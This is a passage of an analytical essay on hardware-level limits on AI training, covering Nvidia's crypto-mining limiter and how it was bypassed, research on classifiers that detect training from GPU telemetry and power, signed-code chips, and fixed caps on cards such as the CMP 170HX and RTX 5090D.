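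He added that AMD's new cards were not ideal for mining anyway. They had a fairly narrow connection to main memory and compensated with a large cache, which stores recently used data on the chip. Games benefit from a cache because they reuse much of their data, but mining reads from random places in a table of several gigabytes, so the data it needs is rarely in the cache. AMD's chips were therefore relatively better at games than at mining, even though they had no mining detector, and no driver change could have widened the connection to memory. However, AMD chose this design to suit games, and miners bought its cards too.

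### What the limiter achieved

Nvidia said it wanted more cards to reach gamers at better prices, but prices were still high in the summer of 2021. Wilson tracked four Nvidia models on a resale site from June to the start of September, just after the Lite Hash Rate cards arrived, and found that they sold on average for 154% to 257% of their launch prices. When the price of ether rose by 1%, the price of an RTX 3080 rose by about 0.22% the same day and that of an RTX 3060 Ti by about 0.19%. Those two cards offered the most mining per dollar, and Wilson concludes that miners were setting their prices.

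Nvidia had begun to limit both cards by then, so this is some evidence that the limiter failed, but it is weak. Wilson did not set out to test the limiter, used the hash rates of unlimited cards, and did not separate limited from unlimited versions. Changes in ether's price also explained only about 8% of the daily variation in the RTX 3080's price.

PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs* quotes NiceHash as saying that the limiter "did not discourage miners at all", though NiceHash made money from miners and so had an incentive to say so. One miner interviewed had bought nearly 30 limited RTX 3060s because more of them were available. Another bought limited cards because resellers had already taken the unlimited ones, and used the limited cards to mine a different coin, which the limiter did not affect. Buyers apparently preferred unlimited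 cards but took what they could get while cards of any kind were scarce.

In March 2021 an unlimited RTX 3060 could make a profit of about $5 a day, enough to pay back its $329 list price in 66 days. A card earning half the income would take somewhat more than 132 days after electricity costs. That would still be a very good investment, provided that the price of ether held up. Even in December 2021, a limited RTX 3080 could earn around $125 a month, according to NiceHash figures repeated in Butt's *NVIDIA's GPU Hash Rate Limiter Deemed Pointless By Cryptocurrency Miners*.

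The fall in ether's price deterred miners from buying GPUs, which the limiter had failed to do. By May 2022, ether had lost half its peak value (Cibean, *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*). An RTX 3080 Ti with its full speed restored then earned only about $3.50 a day and would have needed nearly a year to pay for itself, and Ethereum was expected to abandon mining before that. Card prices were already dropping when NiceHash defeated the limiter, and they did not recover afterwards. Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022.

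Sales of Nvidia's dedicated mining cards, which could not draw graphics, are also consistent with this account. Nvidia hoped the limiter would push professional miners towards these cards, but ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that sales fell from $266 million to $105 million between the second and third quarters of 2021, as gaming cards with the limiter were reaching shops.

The limiter may have helped gamers a little, but nobody knows how many more gaming cards miners would have bought without it. No one seems to have found an effect on card prices, which clearly depended much more on the price of ether.

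### Mining and training as targets

Ethash was a much easier target for a limiter than AI training would be, because it is a single, exact calculation. A miner who read the table 63 times instead of 64 would get a wrong answer, which the network would reject. Training doesn't have to produce one exact result, so a developer can change the number format, the order of the steps or the whole design of the model and still end up with something useful.

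*EIP 1057*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, describes a replacement for Ethash that would have changed part of its arithmetic at random about every two minutes. The change was meant to keep out specialised mining chips, but it would also have made mining harder to detect for a limiter that looked for a fixed sequence of arithmetic. A limiter that monitored memory access might still have worked, since the new algorithm still read a huge table 64 times per guess. Similarly, a limiter for AI could look for operations common to nearly all training, such as large matrix products. But inference and some scientific programs also use large matrix products, whereas no ordinary game spends its time reading random places in a 4.4 GB table. A limiter on a gaming card would also have to allow DLSS, the neural network that raises frame rates, which Nvidia advertised in the same post that announced the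 mining limiter.

Miners also had less freedom than AI developers. No miner could change Ethash alone, because everyone in the network had to follow the same rules. Miners could only write different software to perform the same calculation, but this was enough to recover full speed on most cards within fifteen months. An AI developer controls both the software and the calculation, and a leading AI company can put far more engineers on the problem than a maker of mining software can. However, while an anonymous miner risks very little by running unofficial software, a large company that evaded a limiter required by law could face fines, lose its supply of chips, or be reported by its own employees. These risks would do little to deter a hostile government.

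Nvidia also had a more modest aim than a government that wants to prevent a training run. It only needed to make mining unprofitable enough that gamers would outbid miners for some of the cards, whereas the government needs the developer to give up. A limiter that halved training speed, as Nvidia's halved mining speed, would double either the time or the number of chips needed, and the developer would probably accept one or the other. With training compute growing fourfold a year, working at half speed would set a developer back about six months, and working at 70% speed about three.

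Still, at the scale of advanced training, even a limiter that developers could partly bypass would be expensive. A developer with 100,000 chips running at 70% speed would need about 43,000 more to finish on time, along with buildings and electricity for them. In training, fast GPUs also usually have to wait for slow ones after every batch, so a limiter that slowed one chip in ten could delay the whole run unless the developer found and removed the slow chips. The same limiter would have cost miners very little, because mining cards work independently.

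A training run lasts for months, so a chip could also monitor a program for days before slowing it, which ought to reduce false alarms in games. But the developer could first test software on a few chips until it found a version that did not trigger the limiter, then run that version on all 100,000. Nvidia knew when its limiter had failed because NiceHash sold to the public, but an AI company would keep its workaround secret.

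Nvidia's limiter applied only to its own new products, so miners could buy from AMD or keep using old Nvidia cards with old drivers. No engineering could have closed these gaps. A government could close the first by requiring limiters from every chip maker it has power over, but it could not easily close the second, because the accelerators already in data centres would keep working as before. Chip makers would also have to defend the limiter against their best customers. Nvidia released the driver that broke its mining limiter even though it had commercial reasons to want the limiter to succeed.

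## Can a chip tell that it is training a model?

The third premise of the sceptical argument is that nothing inside a chip can reliably detect what its matrix multiplications are for. Until recently there was little evidence either way. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) listed as an open question whether anyone could reliably sort computing jobs into training, inference and work unrelated to AI. In 2026, several researchers built classifiers that were right about 97% or 98% of the time, though new ways of disguising a job could lower this a lot. Such classifiers are accurate enough to help an inspector in a data centre, but not to decide automatically when a gaming card should slow itself down.

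### What a chip can measure

A few seconds of a program reveal much more about its purpose than a single multiplication does, because 3 × 7 is the same calculation in a game, a weather simulation and a training run. Unlike inference, training includes regular updates to the parameters. Each update takes little arithmetic and a lot of memory traffic, so the GPU briefly draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of an H200, the successor to the H100, and found that the update was the clearest sign of training.

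A chip can also count its own instructions. Ansari cites an analysis by RAND, an American think tank, which suggests that a high share of multiply-adds among all instructions is a sign of AI work. Measuring how busy the matrix units are would serve the same purpose. Either measure should separate AI from most scientific computing, though Linpack and some chemistry programs might look like AI. But neither helps much to tell training from inference, because training and inference both consist mostly of matrix products. Memory traffic helps a little more, because a chip spends less time waiting for memory during training than when a chatbot is writing an answer. But when a chatbot is reading a long prompt, its memory traffic looks more like that of training.

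A cloud company can observe the whole cluster. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues expected a leading training run to stand out because it would use tens of thousands of accelerators fairly constantly, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little data exchanged with the internet. Cloud companies told them in six interviews that providers often collect such data already. Training and inference also differ in power use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of the rated power unused, because the GPUs peak together, while inference left about 21%.

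People outside the building can see much less. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the traffic GPUs use to combine their training results stays on the internal network. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, but so do sites unrelated to AI.

| Signal | Separates AI from other work? | Separates training from inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of multiply-adds, matrix-unit use | Usually | Poorly |
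| Memory traffic on one chip | Poorly | Sometimes |
| Power draw of one chip over time | Well in tests | Well in tests |
| Traffic between chips | Partly, since large simulations also exchange data | Often |
| Number of chips and duration | Only at very large scale | Only at very large scale |

The number of chips and the duration do, however, limit the size of any training run. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can do at most about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 16-bit precision, whatever programs they run, which is below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting. A single card cannot make the estimate because its counters cover only its own work. So even a card that detected training perfectly could not tell whether it was training a student's small model or doing part of an advanced training run.

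### How accurate the classifiers are

The 95% accuracy often cited in discussions of this subject probably measures how well classifiers tell one kind of neural network from another, not how well they detect AI training. Heim and colleagues report the figure for "distinguishing AI workloads across ten different model architectures", and Ansari repeats it as accuracy in identifying AI training. The data came from a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) explains that researchers ran common neural networks for images, language and graphs, labelled the jobs by hand, and recorded measurements such as processor use, memory use and temperature. All the labelled jobs were neural networks, so the classifiers could have scored well without being able to tell a neural network from a game.

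Nobody in that study was trying to hide anything. Heim and colleagues add that such researchers mostly generate their own data on a few types of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be far too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran a much better test. They made about 1,400 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200 accelerator. The runs included training, inference, simulations, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and idle cards. Once a second, they recorded nine measurements that Nvidia's cards already provide, including power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. None of these exposes the user's model or data. They used a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among 400 decision trees, to judge whether a card was training in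 each 30-second period. It was 98.2% accurate, recognising 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of everything else.

The classifier also worked on hardware it wasn't trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of the nine GPU models and tested it on the other, it was more than 99% accurate on undisguised work. But a classifier trained on a single gaming card was often less than 50% accurate on an accelerator.

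Gargiulo and Kulp got a similar result from power measurements alone. They clamped a probe around the supply cables of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it was not trained on. So the third premise is too strong if it refers to a whole program running for several seconds. However, none of these tests involved training an advanced model, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at a time.

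### What disguise costs

Rahman and Tajdari also systematically tested whether disguised training could evade the classifier, a test that Ansari had found missing two months earlier. Over five rounds, they devised new ways to make training look like something else, then retrained the classifier on them. The retrained classifier detected every disguise it had been trained on. On unfamiliar kinds, its accuracy averaged 95.2%, and it was higher still when the disguised training was spread over several GPUs. The classifier did worst against an opponent who had studied its inner workings, detecting only 43% to 87% of the unfamiliar disguises.

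Rahman and Tajdari call this last case a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. With a limiter built into a gaming card, it would be normal, because the maker would ship the classifier to every customer. Retraining the classifier would require a software or firmware update, which owners could decline. Some owners likewise did not have to accept Nvidia's repaired mining limiter.

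Their results also depend on nobody forging the measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids this problem because it belongs to the inspector, but attaching probes to millions of home computers would be impractical.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%, so a developer would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish in the same time. For three of the four methods, a detector trained on the other disguises still caught the training at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule aimed at that method.

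Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whole data centres in simulation. The GPUs in a large training run all compute and then exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Two power readings a second were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. Only one of the eight types of disguise they tried worked well, and they still detected at least 87% of the runs that used it within a day. That disguise did not slow the GPUs down, but the model learned less from the same amount of computation. In a test with a very small model, the developer needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

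Detecting training from rhythmic swings in power use is promising, but nobody has yet tried it on a real data centre. The simulations leave out any equipment large enough to smooth away the swings, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector. The method would be hard to use on a gaming card, since the swings on a single A100 accelerator were only a few watts out of about 370.

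A determined developer could accept this overhead. Even a 3.7-fold increase in compute is less than one year's growth in the largest training runs. The overhead of disguise also limits how much a workload limiter can achieve. If a limiter halves training speed and a disguise has an overhead of only 28%, the developer will use the disguise. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected that classifying workloads from measures such as power use would be difficult when the opponents were governments. They wrote before these experiments, but none of the experiments had an opponent with a government's resources.

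### False alarms on gaming cards

Chip makers might want a training detector for their own reasons, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that monitoring could help companies like Nvidia keep gaming cards out of AI data centres. But most owners of gaming cards are not training models, so even a good detector would be unreliable, because many of its alerts could be false.

Suppose that 1% of cards are training models, and that a detector is 95% accurate both ways. It flags 95% of the cards that are training and wrongly flags 5% of the others. (These numbers are only for illustration.) For 10,000 cards, the result is:

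| | Training | Not training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged cards, or about 16%, are training. In general, if a share p of cards is training, and the detector flags a share d of those and a share f of the rest,

share of flagged cards that are training = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

With Rahman and Tajdari's rates of 98.9% and 3.06%, the share of flags that are correct rises to about 25%. The real share of gaming cards that are training is probably much lower than 1%. If one card in 10,000 were training, the 95% detector would be right about once in 530 flags. Many of the correctly flagged cards would belong to students and hobbyists with small models, whom nobody wants to stop.

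A limiter would also check each card repeatedly. If it checked every 30 seconds with a false alarm rate of 3.06%, it would wrongly flag a four-hour gaming session about 15 times. The maker could remove most stray errors by requiring many flags in a row before the card slowed down. But a game that consistently looked like training would still be slowed down every time anyone played it. Only 36 of Rahman and Tajdari's runs were rendering or video processing, so they provide little evidence about how often this would happen. Nvidia's mining limiter mostly avoided the problem because hardly any other program behaves like Ethash.

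The maker could instead set the detector to require stronger evidence before flagging a card. If 1% of cards are training and the detector still catches 95% of training, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 2,000 for 95% of flags to be correct. In practice, a stricter detector would miss more training.

A cloud company is in a much better position to identify training. If half of its accelerators are training, 95% of the flags from the same detector are correct. It can also ask its customers what they are running. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers require declarations from large customers, check them automatically, and investigate where the classifier is unsure. A customer can clear up a false alarm in a few minutes by phone, but a gamer whose card slows down by itself can only complain to the manufacturer.

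### The argument from computability

There is also a theoretical argument that detection is impossible. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Henry Rice later extended this result to nearly every question about what a program computes.

No procedure can correctly determine, for every program it reads, whether that program would train a model. A rough proof is by contradiction. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, stopping if the prediction is that it will train a model and training one otherwise. The procedure would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

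The proof is correct, but it only rules out a procedure that is right about every program. The same theorem applies to virus scanners, which are useful even though they make mistakes. A limiter can also watch a program while it runs, instead of predicting what it will do. Once the program in the proof began to train a model, it would be no harder to notice than any other program doing so.

The theorem doesn't rule out limits on measured resources either. A chip could count its operations and stop at a set total without determining their purpose, but it would also stop a scientific simulation that reached that total.

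The vagueness of the word "training" seems a more serious problem. An engineer who adjusts a simulation's settings to match measurements by working backward from the error does much the same arithmetic as an AI developer. Whether a computation counts as training an AI model depends on what the numbers represent, and no counter on a chip measures that. In this sense the third premise is right.

### Chips that run only approved code

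A detector could recognise permitted work and flag everything else, so it would not need to recognise training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a mild version of this on one H200. The operator declares what the GPU will run, an inspector records the current the GPU draws while running it, and a detector then flags anything that looks different. Although Kimpson gave the detector no examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training, and at most 0.6% of the declared work.

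These are excellent results, but the model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to the detector. An operator who secretly trained a model during the inspector's recording could also make the detector miss later training without anyone noticing. And when the recording did not include an idle GPU, the alarm was on 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. A company that runs the same chatbot for months could tolerate such false alarms, but a gamer would set off the alarm with every new game.

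A stricter design checks the program itself before running it. Scher and Thiergart describe secure modes in which a chip could run only code that two countries had both approved, without showing either country the other's sensitive data. They discuss this as a way for countries to test each other's AI models. A chip that always worked like this might operate as follows:

1. An authority examines a program and signs its cryptographic fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
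2. The manufacturer builds the authority's public key into the chip.
3. When a user loads a program, the chip computes the fingerprint and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the chip runs the program. Otherwise it refuses.

The H100 already checks its own firmware in this way, and licence locks also rely on signatures.

Checking signatures avoids a classifier's errors, because a program either has a valid signature or it doesn't. Disguising training as a game doesn't help a developer, because the chip checks only the signature. Turing's theorem no longer matters much either, since the authority can reject any program it doesn't understand. However, a flaw in an approved program might let a user run unapproved code inside it, and Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government.

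The disadvantage is that such a chip is no longer a general-purpose computer. A scientist who changed one line of a simulation would need a new signature before running it. The authority couldn't solve this by approving basic routines, because a developer could train a model by combining calls to an approved matrix multiplication routine. It would have to approve whole applications and restrict how users combined them. Game consoles already work much like this, and players accept it because they buy finished games, but researchers and game developers constantly write new programs.

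Scher and Thiergart also propose chips that can only do inference or a few other selected AI tasks, and say that work on developing them needs to start early. A company that only serves finished models could probably use such chips, but scientists and game developers would still need ordinary GPUs, which AI developers could try to obtain.

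## Chips built with slower arithmetic: what AI loses and what other users lose

A fixed cap, such as slower matrix units, less memory or a smaller cache, works without the maker knowing what the owner runs. It can also slow AI without much effect on games. A gaming card that Nvidia sells in China has 29% less AI speed than the standard version and runs games about as fast. The last step of the sceptical argument, that any such restriction either harms other users or leaves AI developers a way round it, is therefore too pessimistic about games. It is closer to the truth about AI developers. Caps on arithmetic make training more expensive, but a rich developer can pay, and owners of one heavily capped chip eventually removed most of its caps.

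### Training without matrix units

The harshest cap on AI arithmetic that still leaves a useful chip would remove the matrix units. The A100, Nvidia's main accelerator before the H100, gives an idea of how much speed would be lost. Each of its 108 processors can do 1,024 multiply-adds per clock tick on its matrix units at 16-bit precision, but only 64 on its vector unit at 32-bit precision. *NVIDIA Ampere Architecture In-Depth* (NVIDIA, 2020) lists 312 TFLOPS for the whole chip's matrix units and 78, 39 or 19.5 TFLOPS for its vector units, depending on the number format.

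Two of these formats, FP16 and BF16, use 16 bits per number, and the third, FP32, uses 32. BF16 covers a much wider range of sizes than FP16 but keeps fewer digits. Developers of large models mostly prefer BF16 because FP16 rounds the smallest corrections in training to zero unless the software scales them up first.

The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If A100s reach 40% of their peak speed, a single chip would take

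6.3 × 10^24 ÷ (0.4 × 312 × 10^12) ≈ 5.05 × 10^10 seconds

or about 584,000 days. So 5,840 chips would finish in 100 days. On the vector units, the developer would need 4 to 16 times as many chips, or 4 to 16 times as long.

| Circuit and format | TFLOPS | Chips to finish in 100 days | Time on 5,840 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix units, FP16 or BF16 | 312 | 5,840 | 100 days |
| Vector units, FP16 | 78 | 23,400 | 400 days |
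| Vector units, BF16 | 39 | 46,700 | 2.2 years |
| Vector units, FP32 | 19.5 | 93,500 | 4.4 years |

The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because only the matrix products slow down. If they take 61% of the running time, as Ivanov and colleagues measured for BERT, then making them 4 times slower makes training take 2.8 times as long, and making them 16 times slower makes it take 10 times as long. Vector units would also wait for memory less often than matrix units do, so they might well exceed 40% of their peak speed. However, the 78 TFLOPS figure assumes that the chip keeps its running totals at 16 bits, which lets rounding errors build up in long sums. A careful developer would periodically move the totals to 32 bits, which takes time.

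A three- to tenfold penalty therefore seems a fair guess. Developers have trained models with this slower arithmetic before. When Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, it described 32-bit arithmetic without matrix units as the default for AI training. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a tenfold penalty sets a developer back about 20 months.

Gamers would lose DLSS, and a few scientists would lose some speed. The A100's matrix units also do 64-bit arithmetic, at 19.5 TFLOPS against 9.7 on the vector units. Without the matrix units, a program made up entirely of dense 64-bit matrix products would take twice as long. Few of the 77 scientific programs that Domke and colleagues studied come close to consisting entirely of such products.

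### The CMP 170HX

Nvidia has already sold an A100-class chip with deliberately slowed arithmetic. The CMP 170HX, released in 2021, was its most powerful dedicated mining card and cost $4,300 at launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*. Nvidia made it from chips that had fallen short of the A100's quality standard. Ethereum mining needs memory bandwidth and whole-number arithmetic, so Nvidia could cut almost everything else without making the card less useful to miners.

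The most detailed account of the cuts is *All GB/s without FLOPS*, a review by niconiconi, a pseudonymous programmer who writes physics simulations. In the table below, the mining card's arithmetic and link speeds are niconiconi's measurements, and the other figures are specifications.

| | A100 (40 GB) | CMP 170HX |
|---|---|---|
| Working processors | 108 | 70 |
| Memory | 40 GB | 8 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,555 GB/s | 1,493 GB/s |
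| 32-bit multiply-adds | 19.5 TFLOPS | 0.39 TFLOPS |
| 64-bit multiply-adds, vector units | 9.7 TFLOPS | 0.18 TFLOPS |
| Link to the host computer | 31.5 GB/s | 0.85 GB/s |

With 70 processors, the card should reach 12.6 TFLOPS at 32 bits. It reached one thirty-second of that, less than a modern desktop processor. But Nvidia had slowed only the fused multiply-add, a single instruction that multiplies and then adds. A program can use a separate instruction for each step instead. When niconiconi rewrote a speed test this way, the card reached about 6.25 TFLOPS, sixteen times its earlier speed. This is almost exactly half of 12.6, as expected if Nvidia had not slowed separate multiplications and additions at all, since each multiply-add now takes two instructions.

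Nvidia probably chose to slow the fused multiply-add instruction because nearly all existing software uses it. The restriction made the card useless for ready-made programs but did not affect mining. Users could usually get around it by changing their software to multiply and add in separate steps. However, standard scientific libraries contain hand-tuned routines built on the fused instruction, and rounding twice instead of once can spoil calculations that are sensitive to rounding errors. At 64 bits, using separate steps halved the speed to 0.09 TFLOPS.

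Some physicists lost very little. FluidX3D, a program that simulates flowing liquids and gases, updated 2,276 million grid cells per second on the capped card. After niconiconi changed two lines of its code, it updated 7,681 million per second, 90% of an A100's speed. A small test program for electromagnetic simulation ran fast without any changes, because its speed depends so heavily on memory speed that even 0.39 TFLOPS was enough. But the card's 8 GB of memory can hold only small and medium simulations.

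AI fared worse. In *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, Xing (2025) ran a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the card and estimated an uncapped card's speed by scaling down an A100's. Even when the software avoided the fused instruction, the card processed prompts at only 14% to 45% of the estimated speed, probably because the software could not use the matrix units. It generated answers at 39% to 78% of the estimated speed, since generation depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which Nvidia had not restricted. Avoiding the fused instruction helped only when Xing compressed the model to about 8 bits per parameter or fewer. In the abstract, Xing claims improvements of more than threefold, but the largest gain reported for processing prompts is 2.3-fold.

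Xing did not try to train a model. PyTorch, the software that most researchers use for training, reached only about 6.3 TFLOPS on the card at 16 bits, one-fiftieth of the A100's 312. Other test programs reached 42 TFLOPS or more, so a developer who wrote custom training software might have narrowed the gap to about sevenfold. Memory would still have been a serious obstacle, because the 560 GB that the 70-billion-parameter model needs would fill 70 of these cards, which could exchange data at less than 1 GB per second.

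In its first years, the card was bad at training AI models and good at some physics. But it couldn't draw graphics and was very bad at scientific work that needs 64-bit arithmetic, so it was not a chip that could do everything except AI.

### How the caps came off

In 2023, niconiconi thought owners were unlikely to remove the caps by altering the firmware, because the card checks it for Nvidia's signature. Three years later, memory was scarce and expensive, which gave people a much stronger reason to try. Tom's Hardware reports that free software now restores much of the card's arithmetic speed and raises its memory from 8 GB to as much as 64 GB, though not every card runs stably with all of it. The price of a used card rose from about $250 to over $1,000 as the news spread.

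The best figures for the restored cards come from a single user, who rented eight of them in July 2026 and posted the results on Nvidia's developer forum as *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. Each card reached 162.7 TFLOPS on large FP16 matrix products and 12.6 TFLOPS at 32 bits, which is exactly the uncapped speed. The matrix units were in the card all along and, in proportion to its 70 processors, should peak at about 202 TFLOPS, so 162.7 is believable for a real program.

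Two caps remained in that test. Arithmetic on 8-bit whole numbers was far slower than it should have been, and the cards exchanged data at only about 1 GB per second.

Later in 2026, a researcher who writes under the name Kate went further with a physical attack on individual cards. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that she got 80 GB of memory and 120 to 126 working processors, more than Nvidia enables on the A100. IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX, una modifica sblocca 80 GB di memoria HBM* reports that nine of her ten cards reached the full memory and the tenth stopped at 64 GB. Headlines claiming that the result is faster than an A100 rest on one FP16 test, in which a modified card reached 85.9 TFLOPS and an A100 reached 72.5. Both figures are far below what matrix units can do, so the test is weak evidence about training. Enabling the fast links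 between cards would need further hardware work.

Her method takes up to 48 hours per card and can ruin the card, which would put off most people who needed thousands. The software has neither drawback. At 40% of the speed in the forum test, about 11,200 cards would be enough to train the 70-billion-parameter model in 100 days, if they could exchange data fast enough. Xing guesses from Nvidia's revenue that it sold between 12,000 and 37,000 of these cards. So the slow links may now be the main obstacle to using them in large training runs.

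The caps on arithmetic and memory failed because Nvidia had only switched the parts off. Leaving the parts out is safer, because nobody can restore matrix units that the maker never built. But Nvidia would then have to design a separate chip for the restricted market, and it could no longer sell flawed accelerators as cheaper products.

### Caps on ordinary gaming cards

Chip makers also cap the performance of gaming cards to protect sales of accelerators, which cost many times as much. AI companies would not pay the difference if the cheaper card did the job equally well.

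The oldest of these caps is on 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need but games do not. Nvidia's GA102 gaming chip runs 64-bit arithmetic at one sixty-fourth of its 32-bit rate. Gaming cards also have less memory than accelerators. The RTX 3090, which uses the GA102, has 24 GB, while the A100 accelerator has 40 or 80 GB. When Nvidia released the RTX 4090 in 2022, it dropped the special links that had let owners join two of its top gaming cards.

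A less well-known cap targets training more closely. The matrix units on these cards can keep their running totals at either 16 or 32 bits. Nvidia's GA102 whitepaper lists the RTX 3090 at 142 TFLOPS with 16-bit totals but only 71 with 32-bit totals. Nvidia's professional RTX A6000 card uses the same chip without this penalty, so the cap is a product decision, not a physical limit. Inference can often use 16-bit totals, but training usually needs 32-bit ones. The cap therefore slows training more than it slows a neural network in a game, without having to detect what the card is running.

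This is a small counterexample to the sceptical argument, but the cap slows arithmetic by at most a factor of two. A programmer can recover some of the lost speed by keeping short partial sums at 16 bits and adding those together at 32 bits.

Around the start of 2018, Nvidia also changed the licence for its gaming cards' drivers to forbid their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. The company said at the time that it did not intend to stop researchers who used the cards on a smaller scale. Such a term deters companies that worry about lawsuits or about their next order of accelerators, but it did not stop the bulk buyers whom O'Gara and colleagues describe.

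Governments could ask for stronger separation than chip makers choose for themselves. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) argues that rules could define gaming chips that are "inherently limited in AI performance". Wentzlaff also co-wrote the throttling study by Ma and Forzani. Ning and Wentzlaff modelled chips that obeyed the American export rules of the time, which limited features such as arithmetic speed and link bandwidth. The best designs read prompts 4% faster than a restricted baseline chip and wrote answers 27% faster, so designers can recover some AI speed by improving features the rules don't limit. When Ning and Wentzlaff added limits on the chip's internal design, the spread in actual performance among compliant designs was up to 42.4 times narrower than with a limit on arithmetic speed alone. They studied only inference, but the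 reasoning should carry over to training.

### The RTX 5090D

Nvidia launched the RTX 5090D in January 2025 as a version of its top gaming card for China, where export rules barred the ordinary RTX 5090. It comes closer than any other product to the chip that the sceptics call impossible, but accounts of it are often confused.

Nvidia officially rates the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion AI operations per second and the 5090D at 2,375, a cut of 29%. The two cards have the same number of ordinary arithmetic circuits, the same 32 GB of memory and the same memory bandwidth.

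Reviewers then measured frame rates in games and found hardly any difference between the two cards. This is to be expected, since games depend mainly on the parts that Nvidia did not change.

The third is a rumour, posted on a Chinese hardware forum around the launch, that the 5090D would recognise AI work and lock itself within seconds. Nvidia's specifications list no such lock, and the official performance cut doesn't require one. Anonymous posts are poor evidence for a working detector of AI workloads, so the 5090D should count as a fixed cap, not a workload limiter.

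The card's fixed cap is mild. Nvidia's rating is for 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mostly for inference, so it doesn't show how much slower the card trains. If the same cut applied to the formats used in training, matrix products would take 1.41 times as long, and training would take about 1.25 times as long, assuming matrix products make up 61% of the time. Needing a quarter more cards would not stop a company that had already obtained enough of them to train a large model.

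A much deeper cut would begin to hurt gamers, because DLSS runs on the matrix units. Suppose, for illustration, that a card takes 10 milliseconds to draw a frame and DLSS accounts for 1 of them. Cutting the matrix units' speed by 29% would add 0.4 milliseconds, which few players would notice. Cutting it to a tenth would add 9 milliseconds and nearly halve the frame rate, so players would switch DLSS off. A government that wanted a tenfold cut would have to accept this, or the maker would have to give DLSS its own small circuit, too weak for training.

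### Throttling the memory system

Ma and Forzani's throttles restrict the supply of data to the chip's arithmetic units without slowing the units themselves. Their design switches the throttles on and off by command, but a chipmaker could just as well leave them on permanently.

Large matrix products are sensitive to this because they read the same data repeatedly. One product in the simulations multiplies a 4,096 × 4,096 table of numbers by a 4,096 × 12,288 table, as a chip might do while processing a long prompt. With tiles of 128 × 128, the result has 3,072 tiles. Computing each tile requires reading 128 full rows of the first table and 128 full columns of the second, which is about 2.1 MB of 16-bit numbers. Computing all the tiles therefore requires reading 6.4 GB, although the two tables contain only 134 MB.

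An A100's matrix units could do the arithmetic in 1.3 milliseconds, but its main memory would need 4.1 milliseconds to deliver 6.4 GB of data. The chip avoids this delay with its L2 cache, a 40 MB store that all the processors share. Once one processor has fetched a row, others can read it from the cache. If a throttle shrinks the cache to 5 MB, much of the data is evicted before another processor needs it, and the matrix units have to wait for main memory.

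When a model writes answers for 128 users at once, the first table has only 128 rows, so the result is one tile high and the chip uses each column of weights for a single tile. It therefore gains almost nothing from keeping the weights in the cache. The chip also has little arithmetic to do while it waits for data, so any extra delay slows the whole multiplication.

Ma and Forzani tested ten throttles and recommend four. The table shows the losses when a throttle cuts a resource to one-eighth of its normal level or raises a delay to eight times normal.

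| Throttle | Loss of speed, reading a prompt | Loss of speed, writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Slower response from the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Less bandwidth from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Less bandwidth from each processor's own memory | 63% | 17% |

The throttles would add little circuitry to a chip with 54 billion transistors. The first three each need roughly 5,000 to 11,000 extra one-bit storage cells, and the fourth needs none. Combining throttles usually adds less than expected, because one bottleneck hides the effect of the other. Combining a smaller cache with slower main memory is an exception, because a smaller cache leads to more requests to main memory.

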